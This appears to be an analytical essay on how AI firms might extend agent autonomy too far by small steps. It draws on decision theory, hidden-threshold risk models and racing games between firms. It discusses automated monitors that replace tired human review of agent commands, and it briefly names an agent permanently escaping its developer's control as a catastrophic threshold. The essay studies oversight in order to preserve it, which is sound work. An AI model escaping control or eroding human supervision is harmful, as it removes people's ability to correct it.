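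Nobody has reached the far end, so people have to estimate how bad it might be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states competing to build superintelligent AI, uses 15% as an evidence-based estimate of the tail risk of catastrophe and acknowledges that the underlying studies are very uncertain. Someone who accepts that figure may still hope for an excellent outcome. That hope matters because the self-torturer's preferences form a loop only if he definitely prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Many people at AI firms would rather reach a world of highly autonomous systems than stay where they are, provided the systems are safe. If they are wrong, they have made a bad gamble, but their preferences don't form a loop.

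### Three models of the harm

Harm may grow gradually, as in Elson's model of the dial, or every step may carry the same small risk, as in Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoker example. Or nothing bad may happen until a step crosses a hidden threshold. The table compares the three models for a chooser who bears all of the harm.

| | Graded harm | Constant small risk | Hidden threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
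| What the next step adds | A little more harm than the step before it | The same small chance of disaster | A chance of disaster that rises as safe steps accumulate |
| Best place to stop | Usually in the middle | At the start or at the end | At the start if the loss is large, further on if it is small |
| What a good record shows | How much harm there has been so far | Nothing, if the chooser already knows the risk | That the threshold lies further on |

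Each model fits some of what AI firms do. Unread code is a graded harm, because a company becomes a little worse off each month as it understands less of its own software. Individual agent actions are more like the smoker's cigarettes, because each may carry a small chance of disaster, but there are far more of them. Anthropic's monitors examined more than a billion decisions in August, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per decision would amount to a 63% chance over such a month. Building an agent that could permanently escape its developer's control would cross a threshold.

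Gradual and catastrophic harms may also be connected. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. On this account, the disruptions are visible but the threshold for catastrophe is not, so a firm that tracked the disruptions might get some warning, while a firm that watched only for the catastrophe would get none.

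### A hidden threshold and a shared loss

A firm could reach disaster by small steps without having any of the self-torturer's odd preferences. Suppose that a firm can extend the autonomy of its systems in 20 steps, one of which will cause a disaster, and that each step is equally likely to be that one. The firm gains 1 unit from every step, but the disaster loses it 30 units and ends the series.

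If the firm bears the whole loss, the first step has an expected loss of 1/20 × 30 = 1.5 and gains only 1, so the firm should refuse it. Later steps are worse because, after k safe steps, the threshold must lie among the remaining 20 − k, so the next step crosses it with probability 1/(20 − k). This probability is 5% for the first step and 10% for the eleventh.

Now suppose the firm bears only a fifth of the loss, or 6. It expects to gain from the next step as long as 6/(20 − k) is less than 1. Before the 14th step, the threshold could be in any of seven places, so the expected loss is 6/7, or about 0.86, and the firm goes ahead. Before the 15th, six places remain, so the expected loss is exactly 1 and the firm is indifferent. If it plans to stop after 14 steps, it has a 14 in 20, or 70%, chance of crossing the threshold.

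| Share of the loss that the firm bears | Loss to the firm | Steps it is willing to take | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Two-thirds | 20 | 0 (indifferent about the first) | 0% |
| Half | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| A third | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| A fifth | 6 | 14 | 70% |
| A tenth | 3 | 17 | 85% |

The firm that bears a fifth of the loss can expect to end up 5.25 ahead. If the whole loss is counted, the expected result is a loss of 11.55. The firm's preferences are transitive because it ranks stopping points by expected value, which is highest at 14 steps. It has nothing to regret by its own standards, and a plan made in advance would only commit it to taking 14 steps. Unlike the self-torturer, who does badly by his own preferences and might benefit from a plan, the firm does well by its preferences while other people bear most of the loss. The remedy is to make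 the firm bear a larger share, and in the example two-thirds is enough to keep it from starting.

The 20-step example assumes that the disaster happens as soon as the firm crosses the threshold. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies experiments whose catastrophes arrive after a random delay, so one may already be under way because of something done long ago. Suppose the disaster in the example appeared only after the last step. The firm would then decide on each step without knowing whether it had already crossed the threshold. Each step would bring a gain of 1 and add 6/20 = 0.3 to the expected loss, so the firm would take all 20 steps and the disaster would be certain.

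A firm could also misread a run of safe steps as proof that the next extension of autonomy is safer than the first. In a model of environmental decisions, Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, describe a "pseudo-learning effect", in which surviving one's actions so far is good news about where an unknown tipping point lies. In the 20-step example, ten safe steps do show that the threshold is further from the start than it might have been, but the next step is twice as risky as the first.

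Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* sets out limits to this reasoning for problems such as climate change. Expected value can't settle some threshold cases because they involve infinities. If a firm counted human extinction as infinitely bad, for example, a one-in-20 chance and a one-in-20-million chance would both have an infinite expected loss, and the firm would have to reject every step that carried any risk. Hedden also argues that some collective problems have no threshold because they involve outcomes that are on a par. Small losses of human oversight might be like this. A company that reviews 60% of its code may be neither better nor worse than one that reviews 55% and delivers more, but the first is clearly better than a company that reviews none.

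### Several firms

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose that two firms are each deciding whether to take the next step. A firm that steps alone wins customers worth 2 from its rival. If both step, neither takes the other's customers, and each gains 0.5 because the market grows. The danger comes from the most autonomous system in use, so as soon as either firm steps, each faces an expected loss of 1, and a second step adds nothing to it. These are the results for one firm:

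| | The rival stays | The rival steps |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stays | 0 | −3 |
| The firm steps | 1 | −0.5 |

If the rival stays, the firm gets 1 by stepping and 0 by staying. If the rival steps, the firm loses 0.5 by stepping and 3 by staying. The firm does better by stepping whatever the rival does, and the same is true of the rival. Both therefore step and each loses 0.5, even though both would have preferred that neither step. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) finds the same pattern in AI development generally, where the only stable outcome is for everyone to accelerate, although coordinated restraint would be better for all.

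Neither firm's preferences form a loop, and the conflict disappears if one person owns both firms, because the combined result is 0 if both stay, −2 if one steps and −1 if both do. The self-torturer's conflict involves no rival, so it cannot be removed this way. A firm can bind its later self, as Quinn advised, but this does not bind its rival. In the table, a firm that has resolved to stay loses 3 when its rival steps, and it still faces the danger.

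The economist David Tan thinks that a larger potential catastrophe wouldn't slow a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could perform every cognitive task that people can. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a developer who is deciding whether to wait. The developer compares a future in which it deploys first and may cause a catastrophe with one in which its rival deploys first and may cause the same catastrophe. The harm from the catastrophe is the same in both futures, so it cancels out, and only the prize for being first affects the decision. A larger catastrophe does, however, widen the range of conditions in which developers deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

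He proposes closing it by making whoever causes the disaster liable for enough of the damage, which in his game means twice the loss each player would suffer, or by sharing the prize so that coming second is less terrible. He predicts that smaller disasters will not deter the race. OpenAI paused work after incidents in 2026, which is some evidence against this, but the pauses were short.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead in any case. If the rival would also wait, waiting avoids the catastrophe, and the catastrophe's cost no longer cancels out when a firm compares waiting with going ahead. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without being forced to. After Amodei's call to pace the frontier, more than 1,300 computer scientists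 signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools for doing so, while critics warned that intervention might mainly protect the leading firms.

In their model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI, and safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the better of the two systems gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk does not fall as the system gets further ahead. The model concerns capability, but it carries over to autonomy if wider permissions also win customers. It has three kinds of result:

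- If the risk is low, both firms race, and they can't sustain an agreement to slow down.
- If the risk is high, racing is not stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.
- In between, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

In one of their illustrations, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, which falls in the middle range. From a level start, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each firm, in units of its starting profit, and racing forever is worth about 0.34, so both would prefer to pace. But if a firm with a small lead slows down alone until its rival catches up, and the rival races throughout, the firm gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make a plan by one firm alone fail.

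The two firms can follow a plan in which each paces until either breaks away, after which both race. A firm that keeps to this plan is doing what it prefers at every moment, because it would lose more from the resulting race than it would gain by breaking away. The firms in the middle range therefore don't need the resolve of Quinn's self-torturer, who has to stop at setting 300 while preferring 301, but each has to be able to see what the other is doing.

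Mutual restraint is hard when firms keep their best systems to themselves. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes a delay between building a system and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more attractive. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. In this model, secrecy such as Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's public assessment makes restraint harder. Evaluators who work inside several firms might shorten the delay without publishing anyone's methods.

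Anthropic's remaining promises cover only part of the model's pacing outcome. In that outcome, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety waits for its rival to catch up, and then both firms pace together. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead covers only the waiting. Its other promise covers joint pacing only if its competitors have already made a strong case that they have contained the risk.

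*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a partly similar conclusion about states. Above a certain level of catastrophic risk, a state does best to pause even if its rival races. Below that level, there can be a range in which both states would prefer a mutual pause but each fears that the other would take advantage of it. Whether rivalry leads to disaster therefore depends heavily on how large the firms or governments believe the risk to be, and nobody has settled how large the risk from AI is.

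If the firms did reach an agreement, they would be a unified collective in Andreou's sense, and her argument would apply to them. Each small extension of autonomy could still look worthwhile to the group, so an agreement that only ended the competition would leave them without a stopping point.

### The best case for the comparison

Hidden thresholds and competition explain much of why firms might extend AI autonomy too far. Quinn's puzzle adds the possibility that a firm compares each level of autonomy only with the previous one. A firm could make this mistake even if it had no competitors and could not pass the loss to anyone else.

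Anthropic's defence of auto mode illustrates the danger. Its experiment showed that auto mode was much better than the old setting, but the old setting had deteriorated because users saw more and more requests and had largely stopped reading them.

When people have too much to check, their supervision weakens. An automated check then does better than the weakened supervision, so the firm adopts it. Staff use the time they save to run more agents, which gives them more results to check, and their supervision weakens again. A firm could repeat this cycle many times. Each replacement would pass a fair test against the arrangement before it, and be acceptable in that sense, without anyone having judged whether the final arrangement is acceptable.

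Voorhoeve and Binmore advise comparing every setting with a single distant one. A firm could apply this advice by testing each new arrangement against a fixed standard, such as a rested engineer who reads every command, as well as against what its users currently do. Anthropic advises that people should still review high-stakes changes, which suggests it thinks such a reviewer is sometimes better.

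This case is an imperfect parallel because one of the steps was an improvement. The classifier probably made users safer if they weren't reading the requests, whereas no turn of Quinn's dial ever reduces the pain. A firm whose steps sometimes lower the risk is not in quite the same position as the self-torturer, but it may still end up with less supervision than it would have accepted at the start.

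### What firms learn from small steps

The comparison misleads most about learning. Quinn's self-torturer learns nothing important from each step, because the trial periods have already shown him how every setting feels. Firms, by contrast, extend autonomy partly to find out what will happen. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends moving in stages, as developers of self-driving cars have done. In its scheme, agents start as assistants while people check their output and correct their mistakes. People intervene less as the agents prove consistent and predictable, but they keep control of risky or ambiguous situations, and rules specify when an agent must refer a decision to a person.

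OpenAI's handling of its long-running model roughly followed this pattern. The firm learned which safeguards it needed by letting its staff use the model. It could have learned the same thing by releasing the model to all its customers at once, but that would have caused much more harm.

A good record can justify more trust. Suppose a firm thinks a certain kind of task is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 10% chance of a serious but survivable accident on each use. It should put the risk of the first use at 5%. After ten uses without an accident, it should put the risk of the eleventh at about 2.6%, because the task is now more likely to be perfectly safe.

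Each safe use of a permission lowers the estimated risk of the next use, whereas each safe step toward a hidden threshold raises the risk of the next step. This is because the firm is repeating a step in the first case and taking a new one in the second. Ten safe uses of a permission are good evidence about the eleventh but much weaker evidence about a wider permission, which may let an agent do things it has never had the chance to do. A firm that cites a good record when proposing a further extension is therefore assuming that the two permissions are similar, and it ought to defend that assumption separately.

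The size of the steps matters only for some kinds of harm. Suppose each step beyond a limit does 2 units of damage, and a firm goes back once it notices the damage. If it moves one step at a time, it overshoots by one step and loses 2. If it moves five at a time, it overshoots by one to five steps and loses 6 on average. But if crossing the limit by any distance causes the same irreversible disaster, small steps don't reduce the risk, and 14 of them are as likely to cross the limit as one jump of the same total length. Diekert finds the same distinction in *Threatening thresholds?*, which models people who share a natural resource. There, gradual experiments can make sense when the damage depends on how far the users have exceeded the threshold.

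He also finds that the users experiment more when the level they know to be safe is worth less to them, and that if it is worth little enough, the only stable outcome is to use up the resource at once. For AI firms, this would mean that a company with a profitable and reliable product has more reason to be careful than one that is far behind and has little to protect. The firm most likely to take a reckless step may therefore be one that is behind.

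In Liski and Salanié's model, the best policy can be to stop experimenting and resume later, because each uneventful month makes it less likely that an earlier step has already set off a catastrophe that has yet to appear. A firm that followed this advice would wait after each extension for at least as long as the harm it feared would take to appear. Anthropic left about five months between offering auto mode to its first customers and making it the default, and planned the next extension about ten weeks after that. These intervals are long enough to notice deleted files or leaked passwords, but probably too short to show whether engineers who no longer read commands are losing the ability to judge them.
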